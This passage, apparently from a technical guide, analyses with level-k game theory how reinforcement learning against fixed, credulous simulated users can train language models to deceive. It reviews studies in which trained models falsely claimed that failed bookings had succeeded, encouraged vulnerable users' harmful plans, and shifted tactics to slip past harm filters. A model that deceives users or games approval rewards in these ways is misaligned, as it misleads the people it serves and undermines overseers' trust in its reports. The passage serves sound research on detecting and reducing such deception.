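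The model's assumption that people act on their beliefs did well when senders reported a state, but it gets much less support from their heads-or-tails game, in which senders announced a plan. Whatever a sender believed about the receiver, two of her four combinations of message and action were best responses, so a random choice would have been right 50% of the time. Senders chose a best response 56% of the time.

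Levels are therefore best treated as a description of how a particular group plays a particular game, and they are a poor basis for calling an individual gullible in general.

### Before calling a receiver naive

- Make sure he knows how the sender's interests differ from his. If he doesn't, he may only lack information.
- Work out what he would earn by believing, given the messages senders actually send in each state. Believing may be his best choice.
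- Ask what he thinks is true after reading the message. He may act on "6" while expecting 5.
- Change the sender's incentives, tell him about the change, and see whether he responds differently. A naive receiver won't.
- Repeat the test with different wording, including vague messages, and in a different game.

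## Read training against a fixed partner as a best response

Experimenters can set a human sender's payoffs, but not how much she dislikes lying or what she expects of the receiver. A developer training an AI system has more control. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different messages, a program scores the result of each one, and an algorithm makes higher-scoring messages more likely. The score is called the reward, and the system's rule for choosing messages is its policy. The developer often supplies the conversation partner too, usually a second language model playing the user. If that partner's behavior never changes, level-k reasoning can help predict what the system will learn to say.

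### From reward to best response

In a simple example, a model has to sell a product with a hidden flaw to a buyer who believes every claim. The model makes eight attempts. In seven it admits the flaw and sells nothing, and in one it denies the flaw and makes a sale worth 1. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents with a method that compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, regardless of whether the message was true. The average here is 0.125, so the lie scores 0.875 above it and each honest attempt scores 0.125 below it. Training on these attempts would therefore make the lie more likely and honesty less likely.

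A partner whose behavior never changes is part of the learner's environment, much like the rules of the game. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which studies attacks on trained agents, states formally that if one player's policy is fixed, a two-player game reduces to a decision problem for the other player. The learner doesn't have to know how its partner works, because it can find out by trial and error which actions are rewarded.

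The policy that earns the most reward in this one-player problem is, by definition, a best response to the fixed partner. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) define level-k policies this way in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* and note that reinforcement learning can compute them approximately.

In the reporting game with a state of 2 and *b* = 1, the message "3" earns the most from a fixed partner that believes what it is told, so training that finds the highest reward settles on "3", the L1 sender's lie. If the fixed partner instead subtracted 1 from every message, as far as the scale allows, the five possible messages would earn −4, −4, −1, 0 and −1, and training would settle on "4", the L2 sender's lie. In both cases, the trained sender ends up one level above its partner without reasoning about levels.

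The system only has to try "3" often enough for the reward to have an effect. It does not need a theory of mind or an intention to deceive.

### D-Day with a partner that believes everything

In Crawford's attack game with *a* = 1.4, a partner that believes everything defends whichever site the sender announces. The sender's four plans then earn:

| Announces | Attacks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normandy | Calais | 1.4 |
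| Calais | Normandy | 1 |
| Normandy | Normandy | 0 |
| Calais | Calais | 0 |

If a policy starts by choosing the four plans equally often, its average reward is 0.6. Both lies earn more than that, so training encourages both at first. Once the average rises above 1, the feint at Calais also earns less than average, so training begins to discourage it. The policy moves towards announcing Normandy and attacking Calais every time, which earns 1.4, compared with 0.583 in the equilibrium of the game without naive players.

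The gain lasts only while receivers believe the message. Once they have learned to defend Calais when they hear "Normandy", the trained policy earns 0. An equilibrium sender still earns 0.583 from them, because her mixture of attacks earns the same whichever site the receiver defends. If a share *p* of receivers still believe the message and the rest have learned to defend Calais, the trained policy earns 1.4*p*, so it beats the equilibrium strategy only if *p* is above 42%. Estimates of the naive share in laboratory reporting games run from about 10% to 35%. If those figures applied here, a policy trained on a perfect believer would earn less from real receivers than the equilibrium strategy, which does not rely on deception.

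A different partner would have produced a different policy. If the developer had drawn the partner from the mixed population in the earlier worked case and kept its behavior fixed, the best response would have been the historical feint at Calais. The feint earned 0.85 in that case, while the plan that earns 1.4 from believers alone earned 0.63.

### How a drift penalty limits the lie

Training for reward alone can damage other things the model does well. Most practical methods therefore also penalize the model for moving away from its starting behavior, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The standard objective is

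average reward − *β* × drift.

The number *β* sets how heavily drift counts. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each message's new probability to its old one, averaged over the messages the trained model sends.

In the selling example, suppose that a share α of buyers believe the seller. Denying the flaw sells to them and to nobody else, while admitting it sells to nobody, so lying gains α on average. If the model lied with probability *p*₀ at the start and lies with probability *p* after training, the objective is

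α*p* − *β*[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

At the best *p*, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × *e*^(α/*β*).

The odds of lying after training equal the starting odds times *e*^(gain/*β*). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general version, which covers any number of possible responses. Each response's probability after training is its starting probability times *e*^(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

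If the model lies 1% of the time at the start, the starting odds are 1 to 99. With *β* = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Share of buyers who believe (α) | Odds of lying multiplied by | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.35 | 33 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

When half the buyers believe the model, its lying rate stops rising at 60% because, beyond that point, the extra sales add less to the objective than the extra drift subtracts. The objective is 0.005 if the model still lies 1% of the time, 0.091 at 60%, and 0.039 if it always lies.

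Under a drift penalty, the lying rate rises gradually with the share of believers, rather than jumping at a threshold as it did under a fixed penalty for lying. When there are few believers, training barely changes the lying rate, even though each lie still increases the sender's payoff on average. For shares of believers in the range found in laboratory experiments, the lying rate after training would be between 2.7% and 25%. A training partner that believes every message puts the share of believers far above the laboratory range, and the resulting lying rate is far above 25%.

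Only the ratio of the gain to *β* matters. With half the buyers believing, doubling *β* to 0.2 cuts lying from 60% to 11%, and halving it to 0.05 raises lying to 99.6%. *LOGIGEN* set the penalty to zero in its main training runs. With no penalty, the highest-earning policy lies every time, however few buyers believe it.

The penalty also keeps the model near its starting behavior whether or not that behavior was honest. If the model began by lying half the time, the penalty would pull it towards lying half the time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting policy gives every action some probability, the best policy under the penalty does too. Honest answers therefore still occur 0.4% of the time with perfectly credulous buyers, but lies would also still occur under a reward that discouraged them.

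### Do agents really specialize in their partners?

The formula describes the result of perfect training. Real training only approximates a best response, so agents might not become fitted to their partners in practice.

Researchers had evidence of this before they trained language models in conversation. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play simple grid games, repeated the training from different random starting points, and then paired agents from separate runs. In laser tag, where agents scored by hitting each other with light beams, rewards were 34% lower with a partner from another run on the smallest map and 72% lower on the largest. In a game of gathering apples, where neither agent had much need to respond to the other, the difference was 0.3%. These results show that agents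 can depend heavily on the habits of whoever they trained with, and that the dependence largely disappears when the partner's behavior has little effect on what works. They don't test training against a fixed partner, because both agents in each pair were learning at the same time.

Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents against mixtures of other policies. They modeled one version on the cognitive hierarchy, starting with a level 0 that acts at random, and it cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5% and 15%. They wanted agents that could play with anyone, and were not trying to predict how people behave. Later work has also used levels to train agents. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trains each level as an approximate best response to the one below, so that agents trained separately can cooperate in a card game. Kalanther and colleagues trained level-k policies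 for a pursuit-evasion game, along with a controller that switched between them to earn the most reward. The controller often chose a policy other than the one designed for the opponent's true level. When the opponent's level is uncertain, the best response to the most likely level may not be the best choice overall.

Language models also get better at beating a fixed opponent, but the reason isn't always clear. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% early in training to 62.5% by step 384, while a model trained against itself won about half its games throughout. *SPIRAL* interprets this contrast as evidence that the first model was exploiting fixed patterns. The win rates alone can't establish that, because a model that had simply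 become better at the games would also beat a fixed opponent more often, and any model should win about half its games against a recent copy of itself. Training against fixed opponents also brought smaller improvements than self-play on other tests, which is stronger evidence.

*LOGIGEN* reports a cleaner comparison between two agents trained with the same language model as their simulated customer. One agent's customer worded its replies almost identically each time, while the other's varied them more. The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward during training, and its score on retail tasks held up with that customer. When a different language model played the customer, the agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent with the varied customer earned less reward in training but eventually did better with the new customer.

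The first agent had apparently found phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from its training customer. This is close to what the best-response argument predicts, except that the agent gained from how it asked rather than from lying. The result supports the general claim about fixed partners, but we can infer little from it about how often agents will gain by making false statements.

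A fixed partner can still be a good training partner. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a user simulator from human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behavior, then froze it. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models that were new to both groups. What an agent learns depends on what the fixed partner rewards, and a partner closer to real people should reward fewer tricks that only work on a simulator.

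### Where the argument fails or weakens

The prediction that training will produce lies depends on several conditions. Each row below changes one of them in the selling example. In the unchanged example, every buyer believes the seller, *β* is 0.1, and training raises the model's rate of lying from 1% to 99.6%.

| The argument needs | Suppose instead that | Gain from lying | Lying after training |
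|---|---|---|---|
| Interests that differ | Honesty sells just as well | 0 | 1% |
| A partner that acts on claims | Buyers ignore claims | 0 | 1% |
| A partner that doesn't check | Buyers check half of all claims | 0.5 | 60% |
| A reward that ignores falsehood | Every lie costs the seller 1 | 0 | 1% |
| A reward that ignores falsehood | Lies cost 1, but a judge catches only half | 0.5 | 60% |
| A model that sometimes lies already | It lies once in a million attempts | 1 | 2.2% |

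It also needs enough training, and a partner whose behavior stays much the same.

Whether interests differ depends on the reward, not on what the developer wants. A developer may want users to get correct answers but reward the model when the simulated user says it is satisfied. A false answer that satisfies the user then earns as much as a true one, and more if the truth would disappoint the user. This is a realistic worry because simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes, as *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out. During training, the model can learn to exploit this and earn approval without doing the task.

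Making the partner suspicious is not enough. A buyer who ignores claims or checks them all removes the gain from lying, but if the developer makes the partner discount every claim instead, training could produce bigger exaggerations.

Penalizing falsehood in the reward addresses the problem more directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a model playing a seller who tries to get a buyer to visit a house. In their formal model, the listener takes whatever the seller states to be true with high probability, which makes it an almost perfect L0 receiver. They measured how much further the buyer's beliefs were from the facts after the conversation than before it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the result as a penalty. This score fell from 0.42 for the starting model to 0.11 after training,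 which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 for an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The seller's success at its task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40, although scores varied widely between conversations.

A language model had to judge what the buyer believed, so the penalty is only as accurate as that judgment. As the table shows, catching half the lies can leave most of the problem in place if the fine only equals the profit from a lie. Doubling the fine to 2 would bring the average gain from lying back to zero. But if some lies are harder to catch than others, training will favor those.

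A model may also go through training without ever trying a lie that would raise its reward. In *LOGIGEN*, a run lasted 1,000 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task, or about half a million attempts. A model that lies once in a million attempts has a 60% chance of never trying the lie in such a run. One that lies 1% of the time tries about five lies in every step. The usual honesty training therefore offers much more protection if it makes lies extremely rare than if it only makes them uncommon.

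Training that stops early or works poorly leaves the policy somewhere between its starting behavior and the best response. When Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded the seller only for success at the task, the misleading effect on buyers barely rose, from 0.42 to 0.44, while the seller's success fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Because this training failed to increase the reward, the result doesn't show whether successful training would have produced more deception.

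Varying the partner helps only if the variation makes lies less profitable. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training with diverse partners to avoid overfitting to one. If the partners differ in wording but all believe what they hear, the same lie works on all of them. Mixing in sceptics reduces the gain from lying, provided the model can't distinguish them from believers. When one buyer in five is a believer, the model ends up lying 6.9% of the time. But if it can recognize believers from the way they talk, it will lie to them 99.6% of the time and to the others 1% of the time, or 21% overall. The paper also warns that models trained on feedback from simulated users can learn to manipulate particular users.

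Retraining the partner along with the model changes the analysis over many updates, but not within a single one. *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in the usual method, each agent's update responds to the other agents as they were before their own updates. So at every step, the sender is still adjusting to a receiver who is about to change.

### A best response without beliefs

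Crawford's levels describe beliefs about other people, and a trained policy may not have beliefs. Calling a trained system "an L1 thinker" would therefore be misleading as a claim about its psychology.

However, the argument uses only the strategy that goes with a level, and a sender can arrive at a strategy without thinking about the receiver, for example through natural selection. *When Less is More* (2025) studies a game in which the sender sees the result of a coin toss, reports it truthfully or lies, and gains if the receiver guesses wrong. A variant of this game describes the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch. The receivers are blue jays deciding whether to eat it. Viceroys that the jays mistook for monarchs survived more often, without needing to know anything about jays.

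The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes the same approach to AI systems. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a mistaken belief, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the sender. This definition doesn't require intention, but it still depends on the sender's beliefs, because it treats the receiver's belief as mistaken if it departs from what the sender believes. In the selling example, an observer can avoid having to determine what the model believes by comparing the buyer's belief with the product description in the model's instructions.

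In one respect, level-k reasoning fits training better than it fits people. A human sender may only imagine a receiver who believes her, but in training the credulous receiver is a real program. The developer can question it and count how often it believes the answers it is given, and training has already rewarded the sender for lying to it.

Beliefs matter more once the partner changes. A person who lied because she expected to be believed has a reason to stop when she learns that receivers have caught on. A policy that only repeats what once earned reward may keep announcing Normandy to receivers who have learned to defend Calais. A language model that can reason about its listener might adapt as the person would, by dropping the lie, or by telling a bigger one if the listener discounts what it says. The policy and the language model could behave identically with the training partner, so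 a developer couldn't tell from the training rewards which one they had built.

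## Compare the prediction with language models as senders and listeners

The best-response argument is a prediction about how training against a credulous partner changes a sender. Experiments on models not trained in the game can't test it, but they do measure the rate of lying at which training would start, and under a drift penalty the final rate depends on that starting rate. Experiments that train a model on an audience's reactions come closer to testing the prediction, as long as the audience stays fixed and acts on claims it can't check.

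### Untrained models in the reporting game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models playing the sender. Four of them (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model saw the same 200 states, all between 0 and 1, at each of five bias levels.

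The language models' usual message, the state plus the bias, reveals far more than any equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured this by dividing the states into 20 equal ranges and calculating what share of the uncertainty about the correct range the message removed. This measure, called normalized mutual information, is 0 for babbling and 1 for full revelation.

| Bias | Models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
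|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. With a bias of 0.12, an equilibrium sender reveals at most whether the state is above or below 0.26. Human senders also reveal more than equilibrium predicts, but they follow a single formula much less closely than these models did.

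The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver was a statistical rule fitted to their own messages, and it subtracted the bias. An honest model would have lost the same amount, because its receiver would have been fitted to honest messages. Refitting adjusts the receiver to whatever code the sender uses, so this receiver is close to the opposite of a fixed partner.

### Why the models add their bias

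Hasani Balyani and colleagues predicted and found "excess truthfulness", meaning messages more informative than in equilibrium. The name is misleading because, with a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the usual message is "0.62", which is easy to decode but false as a report of the state. They interpret the result as showing that the models had no inclination to be strategically vague, in a setting where vagueness wouldn't have benefited them. They don't conclude that the models are honest.

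In level-k terms, an L1 sender reports the state plus the bias, which is the best message to send to a receiver who takes messages at face value. On this reading, the models acted as if they expected the receiver to believe them.

Another possibility is that the models were simply requesting an action. The basic prompts call for one short message and never explain what a number in it would mean. One even describes the model as wanting the receiver to choose an action close to the state plus the bias. The message "0.62" could then be a request, like "I want you to hunt stag", and so not a lie.

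The effect of the instructions fits this last reading best. One prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff and another told it that accurate and honest communication was important, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the difference in results negligible. With a bias of 0.01, only 0.5% of the reports under three prompts combined departed from the formula. Even if every exception came from the honesty prompt, that would be only about 1.5% of the reports under that prompt. If the model had treated its number as a claim about the state, it should have dropped the bias under the honesty prompt, unless it ignored the instruction.

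A simple change to the prompt would help separate these readings. If the researchers told the model that the receiver subtracts the bias, a sender who best-responds would report the state plus twice the bias, while a sender who states what she wants would report the same number as before. They could also ask the model to complete the sentence "The state is ...", so an inflated number would clearly be false. Until someone runs these tests, it is safer to say that the models sent the L1 message than that they reasoned like L1 senders.

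### What a hint changed

Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that some models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has. With a bias of 0.04, for example, it has four ranges, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, compared with 65–80% for GPT-5.5 and 20–64% for the other two reasoning models. The four models without reasoning almost never named a correct range.

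Using the hint made the senders worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. With a bias of 0.12, a sender's average loss is 0.0496 in the equilibrium, compared with 0.0144 if it reveals everything. The receiver corrects for the bias in both cases, so vague messages only add errors.

A model could name the right ranges by recalling a textbook formula, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models' answers reflected what the equilibrium required. They gave the models a number of ranges that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a range from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages. No other model did this more than 2% of the time, so the others may have been filling in a pattern for whatever number they received.

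An error in the program that parsed the messages nearly reversed these findings. The program originally treated "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as the number 0.51, and put both on the same scale. It scored GPT-5.5's messages at 0.17 for a bias of 0.01, when the corrected score was 0.54. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages directly, a sensible precaution for anyone who scores honesty automatically.

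### Messages about actions

The message "I've decided to choose B" is harder to mistake for a request. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose A or B and then write a message to another player, who chose afterwards. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. As in the D-Day game, a sender wins by misleading a receiver who believes the message. Each model played each version of the game 144 times, and no prompt told it to deceive.

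Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice more often when the other player had yet to choose than when the other player had already chosen and the message could not affect the outcome. The same 11 also misstated it more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every outcome paid 0. This suggests they were responding to what a false message could achieve, not just making random errors.

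They lied at most roughly 50% of the time, though, whereas the best response to a listener who is sure to believe the message in this game is to lie every time. A sender in equilibrium also lies half the time, because that leaves the message with no information. Taylor and Bergen mention this possibility but say it would need much stronger evidence. A mixture of L1 lies and L2 truths would produce the same rate.

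The starting rate of lying also depends on the prompt. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt reduced misstatements in eight of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misstating its choices entirely, while Llama 3 70B still misstated its choices at a relatively high rate.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models keep promises. In six multiplayer games, each model was shown every player's public announcement, including one in its own name, and then chose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so a model may not have treated them as its own promises. This could also explain why the models usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise in the reasoning they wrote before departing from an announcement.

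The same experiment gives indirect evidence about how models listen. In the games with two actions, models took individually profitable departures more than 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues calculate the profit on the assumption that everyone else does what they announced. In one game, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers. A model that backs out because others have said they will volunteer is relying on cheap talk. But in another game, ordering the expensive meal is profitable whatever the others do, so the overall figure can't show how often the models relied on what others announced.

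### Measure what the listener ends up believing

Counting false statements misses senders who mislead by leaving things out, and it treats a lie that nobody believes the same as one that succeeds. Belief misalignment, the score that Abdulhai and colleagues used as a training penalty, depends instead on how the conversation changes the listener's beliefs.

Suppose a house has five features that are either present or absent, and the buyer starts out thinking each is 50% likely. For each feature, take the distance between the buyer's probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The total distance at the start is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The seller then makes two true claims and one false one, and doesn't mention the other two features. If the buyer thinks that each claim is 95% likely to be true, the total becomes

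0.05 + 0.05 + 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.05.

Belief misalignment is the change in the total divided by the number of statements, here (2.05 − 2.5)/3 = −0.15. The score is negative because the buyer is better informed overall, despite now believing a lie. Training that penalizes only this score could therefore fail to discourage a seller from lying about the feature that decides the sale and offsetting the lie with truths that matter less.

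Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

The published scores run from 0 to 1, although the raw measure can be negative. If the conversion is linear over the whole range, a score of 0.5 means no change, and the starting seller's 0.42 in the housing task would mean that its buyers ended up slightly better informed than before. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a particular conversation misled anyone.

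Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models with ordinary instructions deceived in about 26% of their turns. This matches the average across four tasks in which a language model judge called between 12% (nutrition advice) and 40% (bargaining) of statements deceptive. The figure is a share of statements, so it doesn't measure how many listeners ended up with false beliefs.

Belief misalignment depended heavily on the goal of the task. When selling a house, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 and the version with further training as an assistant scored 0.67. When persuading a patient to live healthily, the original model scored 0.52 and the assistant version scored 0.33. A seller can gain more from a buyer's mistakes than a nutritionist can from a patient's. The models hadn't been trained on these tasks, so the scores can't show how rewarding sales would affect belief misalignment.

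### Train on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce more messages like the majority's choice. The audience did not change during training and saw only the messages, not the facts behind them.

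The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from a low 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. The version of the training that produced this increase also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The next table shows results for the simpler version, which used only the audience's choices. Its last column shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model.

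| Task and model | False messages before | False messages after | Gain in wins (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 6.3 |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.2 |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 5.4 |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 2.8 |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, as one would expect from the best-response argument, but some of these changes are too small to rely on. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products. If each product got one pitch, Qwen's false pitches rose from about 9 to 15, which could easily be chance. The rise in its false social media posts, from about 17 to 41, is much harder to attribute to chance.

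Lies also can't explain most of the gain in sales. With the fuller training, Llama won about 56% of contests in front of the simulated audience, and 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. If all of those pitches won instead of the usual half, they would add only 1.3 percentage points to its share of wins. Human judges preferred the trained model's pitches at almost the same rate, 56.2%, so whatever made them more appealing also worked on people.

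We shouldn't expect one round of this training to come close to a best response. Suppose 1% of a model's messages contain a lie and a lie always beats an honest message. Choosing the winner of two messages can at most double that rate, because the chance that at least one of them contains a lie is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Five rounds would raise the rate to 28% and eight to 92%.

Qwen's social media posts exceeded this limit. Selection alone could have raised the share of false posts from 1.66% to at most 3.3%, but it reached 4.0%, so the training must also have changed how Qwen wrote. In one example, the untrained model described a bombing without numbers. A version with the fuller training said that 80 people had died, when the article reported at least 78. Readers probably preferred this post because it was specific, not because it added two deaths, and a model that adds more details gets more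 of them wrong. If so, the errors could spread because the audience couldn't check facts, but the audience didn't reward each lie as in the selling example.

### Train until approval stops rising

An earlier experiment with longer training produced clearer lies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. A fixed language model played the users, and in most tasks it was the original Llama-3-8B. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

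In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked for more information as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea.

This is close to the prediction for an L0 receiver. The user believes a claim she can't check, the reward depends on her approval, and training teaches the model to lie, though it almost never did so at first. The main qualification is that Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected such problems. The result shows that training can produce these lies, but not how common they would be with real users, who eventually discover that they have no ticket.

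Another task tested whether a model would treat some users differently. Simulated users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. In one version, only 2% of them rated the model higher for encouraging them, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them and behaved properly with the rest, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. These users approved of bad advice rather than believing a false claim, but the result confirms that a model can learn to exploit a small group if it can recognize the group's members.

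Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Williams and colleagues removed training conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming false successes but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often showed little change in the trained models, so a model can pass these tests and still have learned to exploit its training partner.

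Abdulhai and colleagues had more success when they trained on the listener's beliefs. Penalizing belief misalignment produced the 77.6% reduction described earlier, but the seller's success also fell. Simpler fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced the score from 0.42 to 0.25, and the seller's success stayed at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.33 with this instruction, but Llama 3 70B scored 0.75, the worst result in the comparison.

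### Let agents rewrite their own instructions

A sender can also adapt to a fixed listener without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents competed for a contract, each with a private description of what it could really do. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner using only what the agents said. A second copy of GPT-4o was given the private descriptions and counted the false claims. After a session, an agent could review it and rewrite its instructions once.

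These are the averages for six models when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deception. The agents did lie more, but they were already lying in nearly nine in ten sessions and winning very few contracts. The client evidently didn't reward every false claim, and some of the improvement probably came from better pitches.

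The comparison with honest agents is inconclusive. When the researchers told agents to improve by honest means, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But it also made about 5.3 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without that guidance, so this wasn't honest competition. Ying and colleagues also found that deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones in new scenarios. Qwen, for instance, won every time with a deceptive strategy and 67% of the time with an honest one. That comparison used only nine scenarios.

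An agent that reads a transcript and decides what to change resembles a human L1 sender more than a policy shaped by trial and error does, because the agent can form a view of what the client believes.

### Language models as listeners

A language model plays the audience in all of these training experiments, so the prediction depends on how readily such models treat messages as true and on what information they have about the sender. The listeners in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, for example, were not instructed to suspect deception. A human receiver in a laboratory reporting game, by contrast, knows exactly how the sender's interests differ from hers.

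Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested listeners that did know the sender's goals. A sender described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and could leave things out. The receiver could pay to check a few of the claims and then had to estimate every feature. Five models played both roles. These are the results for the smaller version of the game, with 12 features:

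| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Of the five models, Kimi was the best sender but a poor receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender but a good receiver. GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles, so it doesn't fit the pattern, and five models are too few to establish a general rule.

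More importantly for estimating credulity, the receivers with low payoffs weren't unusually gullible. A receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus a deduction for the checks it makes. All five models were about equally accurate, so their payoffs differed almost entirely because of these deductions. GPT-4.1-mini lost points because it made so many checks.

Two other scores come closer to measuring belief. Each feature has a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. The receivers' final estimates contradicted claims with a total weight between 0.42 and 0.56. Some of those claims were true, with a total weight of 0.22 for GPT-5-mini and 0.05 for GPT-4.1-mini. None of these receivers believed everything, but the scores can't be read as values of α, because a receiver may have rejected a claim after a check showed that it was false.

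When Mahmud and colleagues removed the checks and made claims free, the sender (Grok) lied much more, and the receiver (GPT-5-mini) became more suspicious and less accurate. So a language model can adjust its trust to the rules of the game without further training. Freezing a model fixes how it responds to each conversation, but the model need not be credulous, because those fixed responses may include doubting a seller whose motives it knows.

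Messages can also change a model's behavior for reasons other than belief. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The models switched actions between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them, and they cooperated more with messages. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes the other will cooperate earns more that round by defecting, so the level-k model doesn't predict more cooperation from a believer who cares only about the current payoff. Lorè and colleagues measured how consistently the models acted, and a message can make a listener act more consistently even if the listener doesn't believe it.

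## Test a training partner for credulity and decide how to change it

How much a language model trusts a sender depends on the model, its instructions and the rules of the game, so developers have to test a simulated user in the setting where they plan to train with it. The test below uses the earlier example of a seller who can admit or deny a hidden flaw, and assumes that half of the products have one. It has three parts, and developers can run the first before any training.

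### Measure what a lie earns

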